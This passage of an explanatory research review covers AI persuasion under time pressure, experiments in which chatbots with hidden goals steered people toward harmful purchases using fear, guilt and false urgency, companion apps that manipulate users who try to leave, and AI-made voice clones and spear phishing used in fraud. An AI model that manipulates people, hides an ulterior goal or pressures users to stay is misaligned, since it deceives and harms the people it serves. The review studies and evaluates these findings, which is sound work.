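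A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive than humans overall, though it too was more persuasive when arguing for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues compared it with the human persuaders from their first experiment, which is less reliable than testing both at once. Both models are now old, so the results are better evidence of when an AI has an advantage than of how large that advantage is today.

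*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on newer models, from 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something neutral, and AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than they did.

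Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but they did not become significantly more persuasive. The AI normally produced 294 words in under a second, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent after about a minute and a half, it did no better than the coached debaters.

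Hackenburg and colleagues think the advantage comes from the amount of information. An AI conversation contained about 37 checkable claims, compared with about 12 in the slowed version. Across the groups, the number of claims closely predicted how far people moved, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. Liu and colleagues instead point to the confident style of AI messages, but measures of confident language did not explain the advantage in Hackenburg's data.

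Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes, almost the same as the saver's deadline. If the AI made 37 claims in that time, she would read a new one every 23 seconds. If each claim took a minute to check, she would need 37 minutes to check them all. A human seller typing at a debater's speed would produce far fewer claims, so a short deadline should limit a human persuader more than an AI. However, Greubel's chatbot changed many decisions with replies of three sentences or fewer. The number of claims may matter more for political opinions, which people have often held for years, than for a choice between two unfamiliar funds.

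One of Hackenburg's experiments came closer to an offer. People could give any part of a £1 bonus, a small but real sum, to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p. The researchers had told the AI to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, so it persuaded mostly through information.

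### How the effect fades

In Liu's quiz, people became harder for the AI, Claude, to persuade over time. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, and its lead shrank by about one point with each question, which would leave it about 4 points ahead by the tenth. The decline came mainly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Human persuaders did about as well at the end as at the start.

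People seem to have noticed that Claude was unreliable. Quiz takers went along with Claude 60.5% of the time after they had stayed at least 80% sure of a right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Some quiz takers being more stubborn than others could also explain this gap, but then it should have appeared with human persuaders too, and it did not.

This protection depends on repeated contact with the same adviser and some way to recognise its mistakes, and the saver has neither. A single unfamiliar offer with a 15-minute limit is more like the first question of the quiz, where the AI's lead was greatest.

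These effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the political conversations, most often after about ten. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

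However, people had already given their money by then. A deadline could therefore help a seller by getting the buyer to commit while the effect is strongest, even if it made the chatbot no more persuasive. How much it helps depends on how fast the effect fades in the first hours and days, which a follow-up after several months can't measure. If most of the effect lasts a week, a buyer who waits until tomorrow will probably make the same choice.

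### Measuring reliance on advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure influence more finely than by counting who accepts. They ask for an estimate, give the advice, and ask again. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the saver thinks there is a 5% chance that thieves will empty her account. The chatbot puts it at 80%, and she raises her estimate to 35%. She has moved 30 of the 75 points between her first estimate and the chatbot's, so her weight of advice is 0.4. It would be 0 if she had ignored the chatbot and 1 if she had adopted its figure.

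Like the other measures of influence, this weight doesn't measure whether she was right to change her estimate. A weight of 0.4 is too high if the danger really is 5% and too low if it really is 80%. Predicting a purchase also requires knowing the price of protection and the size of the possible loss. If protection against a $1,000 loss costs $400, the saver should buy once she thinks the danger is above 40%, which takes a weight of about 0.47. At a weight of 0.45, the chatbot has raised her estimate a lot without making a sale, but a slight increase to 0.5 would be enough to make one.

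### Reliance on AI when time is short

Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images with AI advice, both with and without time pressure. Average reliance on the advice was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. When hurried, the experts did not accept wrong advice more often, but their errors were larger when they did accept it.

An example shows the difference between those two results. Suppose the true share of tumour cells is 30%, two experts first say 30%, and the AI says 60%. The expert with plenty of time might change her answer to 40%, and the hurried one might change hers to 50%. Both have accepted wrong advice once, but the hurried expert's error is twice as large.

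If the averages applied to the saver, who starts at 5% and hears 80%, she would put the danger at 41% without time pressure and at 45.5% with it. She would then pay up to $410 for protection without time pressure and up to $455 with it. Time pressure would change whether she bought only if the fee fell within that narrow range. It would matter more if she were deciding how much money to move, because a larger error would then cost her more directly.

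This is modest evidence that people rely more on AI when hurried, since both the increase and the group were small. The participants were also experts using a tool that was sometimes wrong, which is quite different from customers dealing with a sales chatbot. An expert can check the advice against her own trained judgement, and the tool doesn't counter her objections.

Other studies have found that people rely less on AI advice under time pressure. Both results are plausible, because following advice saves time only in some situations. If a recommendation appears before people have formed a view, and they can accept it with one click, following it is quickest. But people who already have an answer, and would have to stop and read an explanation, save time by ignoring the advice. A chatbot that opens with a warning and a "protect it now" button makes its advice quick to follow, although ignoring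 the whole message is even quicker.

The accumulation model described earlier also allows either result. When the offer is bad but not obviously so, the chatbot's opening line might only move the saver's starting point closer to accepting, or its arguments might make the evidence look as favourable as it previously looked unfavourable, changing the drift rate from −0.5 to +0.5. The table shows how much each change would raise her chance of accepting.

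| How the chatbot influences her | Gain with a careful saver | Gain with a hurried saver |
|---|---|---|
| A head start of 0.5 | 9 points | 27 points |
| Evidence that looks favourable | 76 points | 46 points |

A deadline therefore helps a chatbot that relies on first impressions and hinders one that relies on argument, because argument takes time to build up. Hackenburg's finding that the number of claims predicts persuasion suggests that argument matters a good deal. The brief replies in Greubel's experiment could have persuaded people through first impressions or through argument. A seller could also use both, opening with an alarming line and following it with a long list of reasons. Under the model, the size of haste's effect would then depend on whether the opening line or the reasons influenced the buyer more.

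### Advice and "I don't know"

There is also evidence that people who receive AI advice become less willing to say "I don't know". This matters for an offer because the best response is often to find out more. A saver who is 70% sure that a message comes from her bank should call the bank before she either dismisses the message or moves $10,000.

An expiring offer pressures people to decide, because anyone still undecided when it expires has in effect refused it. A confident chatbot could add to this pressure by making a person feel that she knows enough to act. The deadline and the chatbot might then work together even if the deadline did not make her trust the chatbot more. But this would not necessarily produce more buyers, because some people who stop hesitating will say no. And if the advice is good, it is a mistake to hesitate.

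### The combination that nobody has tested

No experiment has directly tested whether a deadline makes an AI persuader more effective at selling an offer. Studies by Greubel, Salvi, Liu, Hackenburg and their colleagues measured AI persuasion, but none compared people with and without a deadline. Rosbach and colleagues varied time pressure, but their AI was not trying to sell anything. It is reasonable to believe that deadlines and AI persuasion reinforce each other, but this is an inference from separate findings.

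A direct test would need at least four groups: people choosing alone or with a chatbot, each with or without a deadline. Greubel's funds would suit this test because the chatbot could promote either the better fund or the dominated one. The chatbot cut correct choices by about 29 points when it promoted the worse fund. In Olschewski and Rieskamp's experiment, time pressure by itself made people choose dominated gambles about 6 points more often. If the two effects add up, hurried people with a chatbot promoting the worse option would do about 35 points worse than unhurried people choosing alone. Only a larger drop would show that the deadline had made the chatbot more persuasive.

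Such an experiment would have to be large. With 300 people in each group, about as many as Greubel and colleagues had, it would reliably detect only an extra effect of around 16 points or more. Detecting an extra 6 points would take roughly 2,000 people per group, so a small study that found no extra effect could not rule out one of that size. Participants would also need to be able to look things up or ask someone else, since a deadline may do much of its harm by preventing that.

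## Urgency and fear in what AI systems say

Chatbots can sell a product without hurrying or frightening anyone, as Salvi's work on sponsored books showed. A chatbot using false urgency could give each customer a different deadline and mention it just as they were about to leave. In recent experiments, models with a hidden goal used fear more often than false urgency, and there is little good evidence that either made them more persuasive.

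### How often models use manipulative cues

Akbulut and colleagues, whose definition of manipulation appeared earlier, made the largest count. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people (3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India). Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100, then either exchanged at least five messages with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or turned over a set of information cards, and then rated their opinion again. Some considered a public policy, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. Others split an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented health supplements.

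The model always had the goal of promoting one side and hid this from people. The researchers told it to use manipulative cues with one group. With another, they gave it only that goal and told it not to deceive people or make up facts. The cards also favoured one side, so they show the effect of reading one-sided information rather than neutral information.

The researchers looked for eight cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false urgency or scarcity, false promises, pressure to conform, attacks on an out-group, attempts to make people doubt their own perception, and attempts to make them doubt the sources around them. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. Fear, attacks on an out-group and guilt were the most common. These figures cover only the policy conversations.

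If cues appeared at random, five replies would contain at least one cue 37% of the time at the lower rate of 8.8% per reply, and 84% of the time at the higher rate. Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, so fewer people than that would have seen one.

Another language model did the counting. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples that experts had labelled, but only 57% of the time on a harder set with many borderline cases. Experts who reviewed a small sample of the harder cases agreed with the model only slightly more than chance, and with lay people no more than chance. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is more trustworthy because the same model counted both.

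The definitions also affect the count. A reply counted as an appeal to fear only if it exaggerated or invented a danger. But false urgency covered any pressure that stressed limited time, so a reply that pressed someone to act before a real deadline might have counted too.

The model seems to use cues far more often when it has a covert goal. In simulated conversations, where a second AI played the participant, the model used cues in 22.3% of replies when it had a covert goal and in 1.9% when its task was to help the person decide. Simulated people may not behave like real ones, but this suggests that a chatbot with nothing to sell would seldom use these cues.

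Companies can also ask an AI for urgency directly. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (Agrawal, 2026) describes an online shop whose AI chose between urgency, value, popularity and novelty when writing to different groups of customers. Clicks rose by 12.5%, but that figure combines all four approaches.

### Did the cues change people's minds?

The top half of the table covers people who started on the side the model or the cards opposed. The bottom half covers everyone and gives the share who used some of their bonus money to back their final choice, by investing it, donating it to a campaign group or spending it on a trial of the supplement.

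| | Cards | Covert goal only | Told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides: investing | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Switched sides: policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Switched sides: health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Committed money: investing | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Committed money: policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Committed money: health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had its strongest effects on investing, the subject closest to the saver's decision, partly because the cards were weak on that subject. Among people who were neutral or already leaned toward the promoted side, the cards clearly strengthened the views of 17% on investing, 47% on policy and 58% on health. When instructed to use cues, the model did so for 49%, 56% and 59%. It therefore did not strengthen more people's views on investing than on the other subjects, but investing does stand out for switching sides, however the effect is measured.

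Each fund had some advantage over the other, so these results don't establish that people chose badly. The bonus also went into the split the participant had already chosen, so investing it may partly reflect confidence in their own plan.

The policy experiments test the cues best because they randomly assigned people to versions of the model. When the model was instructed to manipulate people, the share of its replies containing a cue more than tripled, but the share of people switching sides rose only from 46% to 49%. That difference could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a drop of about 2 percentage points to a rise of about 10, so they don't rule out a useful benefit to a persuader.

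Even this tests an instruction rather than any particular cue. Most replies in both groups contained no cue, and the paper mentions a ban on deception only for the version with the covert goal. Elsewhere, the instruction clearly raised the share of people switching sides on health, from 41% to 55%, and the share whose views on investing grew stronger, from 42% to 49%. But the researchers did not count cues in those conversations, so it isn't clear that the cues were responsible.

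The results also varied by country, with Indian participants differing significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to act on their choice or pay for it, although fewer of them had become more sure of their views. A bank that tested its chatbot only on Americans would learn little about how it affects customers in India.

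### Why fear might only seem to fail

Akbulut and colleagues also found that people were less likely to change their minds in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those with attacks on an out-group or doubts about other sources. These results are from a corrected version of the paper, which the researchers made after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

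The model decided when to use fear, and it may have done so mostly with people who were already resisting, so the results don't show that frightening people backfires. In an invented example, a model has 2,000 conversations, half with people who are open to persuasion and half with people who are resistant. A fear appeal raises everyone's chance of switching sides by five percentage points, but the model uses one with only 10% of the open people and 50% of the resistant ones.

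| Switched sides | Open people | Resistant people | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fear appeal | 540 of 900 (60%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 640 of 1,400 (46%) |
| Fear appeal | 65 of 100 (65%) | 125 of 500 (25%) | 190 of 600 (32%) |

Fear helps persuade both kinds of people, but the last column makes it look counterproductive because most of the people who received a fear appeal were already hard to persuade. The same problem could make a useless cue look effective. For example, if someone complains about politicians, the model may join in, and the person may then agree with a conclusion she was already close to.

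The topic could mislead in a similar way. Frightening arguments are easier to make about facial recognition than about farm subsidies, and people may also hold firmer views about facial recognition. Longer conversations give a model more chances to use each cue, and they may be longer because the person is unconvinced.

The negative result for fear could still be real. Witte's model predicts that people will resist a frightening message if it offers no convincing way to avoid the danger, and signing a petition is a weak remedy for most dangers. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to choose at random who receives a fear appeal. The study also made many comparisons without correcting for how many it made, so a few of the correlations may be due to chance.

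The paper does not describe a clear pattern for false urgency. Its analysis covered only cues with more than 150 observations. With about 2,400 policy conversations with the model, a cue would have had to appear in roughly one in 16 of them, if each conversation counted once. The paper does not state whether false urgency reached that level. It was either too rare to analyse or had no association worth reporting. Either way, the largest study of AI manipulation offers no evidence that false urgency works.

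### A hidden goal, with and without a list of tactics

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot with a hidden goal influences people more when it also uses manipulative tactics. Each of the 233 participants considered three imaginary situations. Some chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to handle an emotional problem, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. Among the products, for example, one harmful option probably did not exist, one exceeded the budget, and one had a low price but an expensive subscription.

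People rated the options, talked to one of three chatbots for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again. All three ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The first tried to help. The second had a hidden goal of steering the person toward a particular harmful option. The third had the same goal and a list of eleven tactics from research on manipulation, including urgency and guilt.

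| | Helpful chatbot | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved toward the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: moved toward the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The hidden goal roughly doubled harmful moves in purchases and more than tripled them in emotional problems. The list of tactics had no measurable additional effect. This agrees with Akbulut's policy results. The harm is easier to judge here because each situation had a best answer.

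The second chatbot was given more than a goal, though. It was instructed to consider the person's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy, and it had the person's personality scores. It may have found much the same tactics as the third chatbot by itself, but Sabour and colleagues could not check because they classified only the third chatbot's replies. The two manipulative groups for purchases also had only 38 people each, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

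The third chatbot rarely used urgency, even though the tactic was on its list. Urgency appeared in 3.0% of its replies about purchases and 0.3% of those about emotional problems. Fewer than 40 replies about purchases used it, far too few to test whether it worked. In replies about purchases, the chatbot much more often associated the harmful option with pleasant feelings (29.8%) or diverted attention from the option's drawbacks (23.1%).

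Fear was not on the list, so we can't conclude anything from its absence in the results. Still, a chatbot selling a fitness tracker can say more about enjoyment than about danger. The saver's bank, however, is selling protection, and appealing to fear is the obvious way to sell it.

Among people choosing products, 29% of those who talked to the chatbot with the list later mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those who talked to the one without it. That difference could be due to chance, but nobody who talked to the helpful chatbot mentioned such signs. Obvious tactics may therefore reduce trust in a seller without increasing sales. No one in the experiment spent money, and people might have been more suspicious if they had.

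### An experiment that combined fear and deadlines

Only one of these studies assigned people to receive urgent messages and reported a separate result for those messages. In *When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026), 120 people each completed 12 tasks in which an AI made a suggestion. Some replies were neutral. Others appealed to authority, what most people think or the common good, or used what the researchers called emotional urgency. The researchers varied the order of the conditions and the strength of the appeals.

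They scored the responses on an index from 0 to 1, where a higher score means the person was more vulnerable to the message. Emotional urgency averaged 0.53 and neutral replies 0.22. Appeals to authority scored highest, at 0.58. The score for emotional urgency rose from 0.37 for mild messages to 0.69 for strong ones.

The condition combined fear, scarcity and deadlines, so the result doesn't show that urgency alone works. One of the three could have produced the whole effect. A frightening message with no deadline might have worked just as well, or a deadline might have worked only because the person was already afraid. The saver therefore can't tell from this result whether to worry more about the warning or the 15-minute deadline.

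A second problem is that the index combines whether people followed the suggestion, how their trust in AI changed and how emotionally they reacted, and the paper does not state how it weights them. If the three parts counted equally, a frightening message that raised the emotional score from 0.1 to 1 without changing any decisions would raise the index by 0.30, almost the whole gap between emotional urgency and neutral replies. A separate figure for how often people followed the suggestion would have been much more useful.

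Some of the paper's statistics are also inconsistent. It reports that message type explains 0.41 of the variation in the index, but the test result printed beside that figure implies about 0.19. It gives the correlation between manipulation strength and the index as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another. Asif and colleagues report that the effects lasted at least a week, with a persistence score of 0.57 for emotional urgency. Neutral replies scored 0.32 on the same measure, so some of what it measures is unrelated to manipulation.

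At most, the experiment suggests that people react to messages combining fear with urgency. It is weak evidence that these messages change people's choices, and no evidence about deadlines alone. Luguri and Strahilevitz tested urgency separately, on ordinary web pages, and found that telling people to act now did not make them more likely to buy identity protection.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

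The clearest evidence of pressure in products people already use comes from AI companions, chatbots sold as friends, partners or sources of emotional support. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps replied when a user said goodbye. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and classified them by hand.

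Five of the six apps replied manipulatively to 37.4% of goodbyes on average, and their rates ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did. The most common tactic was to suggest the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied leaving would hurt the companion, demanded an answer, or hinted at something the user would miss. A few described the companion physically holding the user back.

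These rates are far higher than the 8.8% that Akbulut found, but they aren't directly comparable because De Freitas and colleagues looked only at the moment of leaving, when an app that earns money from attention has the most to gain from pressure. Some of the apps also let users create characters, so a possessive character may be following its creator's script rather than a company's plan to keep people online. Flourish gave no such replies, which shows that a companion app can operate without them.

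The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a prepared goodbye. The companion answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. People could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
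|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Begs the user to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five replies kept people longer, and the hint of something left to say worked best. Curiosity explained much of the response to the hint, while anger led people to send more messages after the other replies too, often to object. Enjoyment and guilt did not explain why people stayed. About three quarters of those who kept writing after a manipulative reply repeated that they were leaving. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it did not depend on a long relationship.

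None of these replies set a deadline, and nobody had to accept an offer. The hint does resemble an expiring offer, because a user who leaves misses whatever the companion has to say. But she risks almost nothing by staying another minute, whereas the saver has $10,000 at stake. The researchers also told everyone to say goodbye after a fixed time, so some people may not have wanted to leave. These results are good evidence that a chatbot can delay someone's departure, but they provide little evidence about whether it could use the same tactics to sell them something.

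Delay could still matter to the saver. If she tells the chatbot she is going to call her brother, a reply that keeps her reading uses up part of her 15 minutes and gives the chatbot another chance to persuade her. An extra 82 seconds, the difference between the hint and the polite farewell, would be about a tenth of those 15 minutes.

People may resist manipulation if they recognise it. In a summary of the research, also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas (2026) reports that people who suspected manipulation were less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity. Companies also have some reason to avoid the crudest tactics. When 1,137 people read a short exchange with an imaginary app, begging and physical restraint made them more inclined to stop using it and to warn others. The curiosity hint had neither effect, although people rated it as more manipulative than a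 neutral goodbye. A company that cared only about keeping its users would therefore still use the hint.

### Companies' rules and tests

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, forbids manipulating users against their interests, for example by creating false urgency, exploiting their emotions or making threats. Businesses that build products on Claude cannot turn this protection off. The constitution does allow appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant, so Claude could warn the saver about a real theft, even if the warning frightened her, but should not invent a 15-minute limit.

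OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, covered manipulation in more general terms in its December 2025 version, which the company has since reorganised. That version ruled out using OpenAI's models for targeted or large-scale manipulation. It also barred the models from steering users to serve the models' own agenda, including by psychological manipulation.

Rules like these describe what a company wants its models to do. GPT-4o followed Sabour's instructions to steer people toward harmful products, and some of Salvi's chatbots praised sponsored books with unsupported claims. Models have also pressured people in safety tests. So even if the company that made a model has a rule against pressuring people, a customer can't assume that a chatbot using that model will follow it.

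Developers can test for this before they release a model. Google DeepMind used the method that Akbulut and colleagues describe to produce the manipulation results it published with Gemini 3 Pro. The experiments suggest that such tests should measure both what a model says and what people do in response. On policy questions, counting manipulative cues alone would make the model instructed to manipulate look more than three times as bad as the one given only a covert goal, although both changed about the same number of minds. Measuring only changed minds would miss the attempt to manipulate, and would also count people whom the model persuaded with good arguments.

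A test of a model's influence on one subject may also be a poor guide to its influence on another. A developer that tested only health advice might conclude that its model had little influence, and then sell it to a bank. Even a good test on investing would not cover everything a bank might later tell the model to do, so the bank would need to test its own chatbot as well.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

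The European Union's AI Act is the main law aimed directly at manipulation by AI. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, and has a similar harm requirement. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

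Suppose the bank's chatbot invents both the threat and the 15-minute limit. The harm could well be significant if the saver loses $10,000 as a result, but probably not if she spends $50 on protection she doesn't need, even though the chatbot deceived her in the same way. If the bank sold that protection to a million customers this way, it would take $50 million from them, but it is less clear whether their small losses would together meet the threshold.

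Akbulut and colleagues use a lower standard in their tests, partly because small individual harms can become large ones across a society, and partly because researchers can't ethically cause participants significant harm to see whether a model is capable of it. A developer's test could therefore find manipulation that Article 5 does not ban. Developers who follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI assess the risk of harmful manipulation before anyone has been hurt. This narrows the gap, but like Article 5, the code concentrates on serious outcomes.

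The older consumer law is more useful for the saver's $50 purchase. Its ban on false time limits applies to a seller's chatbot as well as to a countdown on a web page, and it does not require a minimum level of harm.

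## Fraud that uses AI-made voices and messages

Consumer law restrains a real bank, but not a thief who pretends to be one. The thief can use a deadline, fear, authority and secrecy together to pressure a saver, who stands to lose money. She could make a mistake by trusting the thief or by ignoring her real bank, which may also call about a real theft. AI lets the thief clone voices, write fluent messages tailored to each victim, and hold conversations at almost no cost.

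### An impostor call from the victim's side

*How scammers exploit fear and urgency to target victims* (Chor, 2026) describes the case of "June", a communications professional in Singapore. One Friday in February 2025, a man who said he worked for Citibank called her at the office and told her the bank had detected fraud on her credit card. She had experienced card fraud before and was busy, so she believed him. She could easily have hung up and called the bank to check, but she saw no reason to.

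The man then connected her to a "police officer" and a "representative" of Singapore's financial regulator, who told her she was a suspect in a money-laundering case. Hearing three people agree feels like confirmation. Suppose June thought there was a 50% chance that the first caller was honest, and that each official was nine times as likely to back him up if he was honest as if he was lying. Two independent confirmations would raise that chance to about 99%. But the caller had supplied both officials, so their agreement was not evidence of his honesty, and the chance was still 50%.

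Next they told her that she had to appear in court, that a court order required them to freeze her assets, and that she couldn't go to work. By then she was very stressed, and stress makes it harder to think a story through. Staying away from the office would also keep her from colleagues who might have questioned the story. And someone who thinks she is a suspect in a criminal case has reasons to keep quiet about it without being told to.

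Finally, they told her to protect her money by moving at least 80% of it to a new account at another bank. She felt she had to act fast. She had moved about half of that amount when her bank, DBS, called and stopped her.

All this took three to four hours, so June had time to make a phone call. She was under time pressure, but she did not check because she had no reason to doubt the callers and was hearing only from them. She described the events for an article about fear and urgency, after learning that they were a scam, so her account is better evidence of what happened than of why she went along with it.

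Chor doesn't mention any use of AI in the call. Cloning a voice would have added little, because June didn't know how any of these people were supposed to sound.

### What the FBI counted

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) began counting AI-related complaints in 2025. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 of them, with losses of about $893 million. These complaints accounted for 2% of all complaints that year and 4% of the $20.9 billion in losses. People aged 60 and over lost $352 million of the AI-related total.

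| Type of fraud | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints | Losses in all complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632 million | $8,649 million |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30 million | $3,047 million |
| Tech or customer support | 574 | $19 million | $2,135 million |
| Romance and other abuse of trust | 626 | $19 million | $929 million |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7 million | $798 million |

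Investment fraud accounts for most of the AI-related losses, with an average loss of about $145,000 per complaint. Calls in which a relative seems to be in trouble are a much more familiar example of AI fraud, but victims reported losing only a little over $5 million to them. It isn't clear that all of those calls used AI.

These figures could be too low or too high. The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" if it mentions AI at all. A victim who never suspected that a voice was cloned won't mention it, and many fraud victims never file a complaint. But someone who lost money on a fake "AI trading" platform could be counted even if the criminals used no AI. The breakdown by type adds up to only about 13,500 complaints and $799 million, so the shares are approximate.

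### Where the 30-minute figure comes from

More than half of UK victims paid scammers within 30 minutes, according to the summary of a June 2026 TechRadar article, *AI deepfakes are now convincing enough to trick people easily* (Udinmwen, 2026). The figure comes from Kaspersky, which sells security software. In April 2026, the polling company Censuswide surveyed 2,806 victims of messaging scams in 12 countries, according to Kaspersky's *AI-powered scams impersonating everyday brands are costing consumers money and destroying trust*.

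The British result first appeared on June 1 in Kaspersky's *Scam Cartels Targeting Brits' Wallets by Messaging Apps* (2026), which reported that 56.67% of victims had handed over money or personal information within 30 minutes. They can't all have paid, because only 51% of victims had lost any money. The opening of a second press release, Kaspersky's *Gone in 60 seconds* (2026), mentioned only money, which may be how the error spread.

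The figure also seems to rest on few people. Most of the British percentages fit a sample of 251 (for example, 43.82% is 110 out of 251), but 56.67% and the 12.22% who took less than five minutes do not. Those two fit a group of 90 or 180, perhaps the people who had handed something over. If so, about 20% or 41% of all the British victims did so within half an hour, rather than over half.

Even with an exact figure, we couldn't tell whether people who decide quickly are more likely to become victims, because the survey left out everyone who received the same messages and didn't fall for them. Some of these scams are also quick by nature. For instance, 38% of the British victims had encountered fake delivery notices, and filling in a form takes only a few minutes. Over half of the British victims believed that scammers had used tools such as deepfakes or synthetic voices, but nobody checked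 whether they were right.

### How well people recognise cloned voices

In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) had 1,290 people listen to pairs of short recordings and judge whether both came from the same speaker. The recordings featured the voices of 100 American public figures, and some were clones made with commercial software.

| Pair of recordings | Judged to be the same person |
|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one speaker | 69% |
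| A real recording and a clone of that speaker | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different speakers | 26% |

People are unreliable at matching voices even when no AI is involved. They judged two real recordings of one speaker to be different people 31% of the time, and recordings of two different speakers to be the same person 26% of the time. Clones closed about three quarters of the gap between a different speaker and the real one in how often listeners accepted them as the same person. Listeners accepted clones more often, about 80% of the time, in an earlier experiment by Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), which *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) describes. In that experiment, they correctly recognised a recording as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

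A clone could be easier or harder to spot in a real call than in these experiments. People match familiar voices better, and a grandmother knows her grandson's voice, whereas Tang and Groh's listeners mostly failed to name the speaker. But those listeners heard a real recording seconds before the clone and knew they had to compare the two. The grandmother has only her memory to compare the voice with, she is frightened, and it may not occur to her that the voice could be fake.

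*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 22 participants could tell human voices from AI voices in the opening lines of scam calls. The researchers recorded four scripts, such as a bank fraud alert and a lottery win, with each voice reading them once calmly and once urgently. Participants identified the voice correctly 37.5% of the time, but this score can fall below chance because "unsure" answers counted as wrong. A separate analysis found that they had essentially no ability to tell the voices apart. Many took pauses and "um" as signs of a human speaker, but the AI voices had these too.

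This experiment also kept the words the same while varying how urgent they sounded. "Human" was the most common answer for all four urgent AI recordings, but for only two of the four calm ones. An urgent tone may help an AI voice pass as human, though with so few recordings and listeners, the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers didn't ask whether listeners would have done what the caller wanted. The saver could correctly recognise a human voice and still be defrauded by the caller.

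### How often people fall for AI-written messages

Researchers can measure behaviour more directly with spear phishing (fraudulent emails tailored to the recipient). In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) divided 101 people into four groups and counted how many clicked a link.

| Who wrote the email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Control group | 12% |
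| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with human help | 56% |

With about 25 people per group, the gap between the AI's emails and the control is far too large to be chance. The match with human experts is less certain, because groups this small could hide a true difference of 20 points. The AI also researched the targets itself, and 88% of its profiles were accurate. Even if it only equals an expert, it can write to thousands of people for very little money.

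Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested this on a larger group, about 7,700 people, in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. Their software looked up each person online and used what it found to write the email. These emails had about 2.7 times the click rate of traditional ones.

In *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 180 American workers rated emails that GPT-4o had written about their jobs, using four levels of personal detail. Each extra level raised the odds of someone choosing to open the link by 28%. For example, if 20% would open it at the lowest level, about 34% would at the highest. But details that were wrong, or that didn't suit the way colleagues normally communicate, made people suspicious. Participants knew the emails were fake and only said what they would do.

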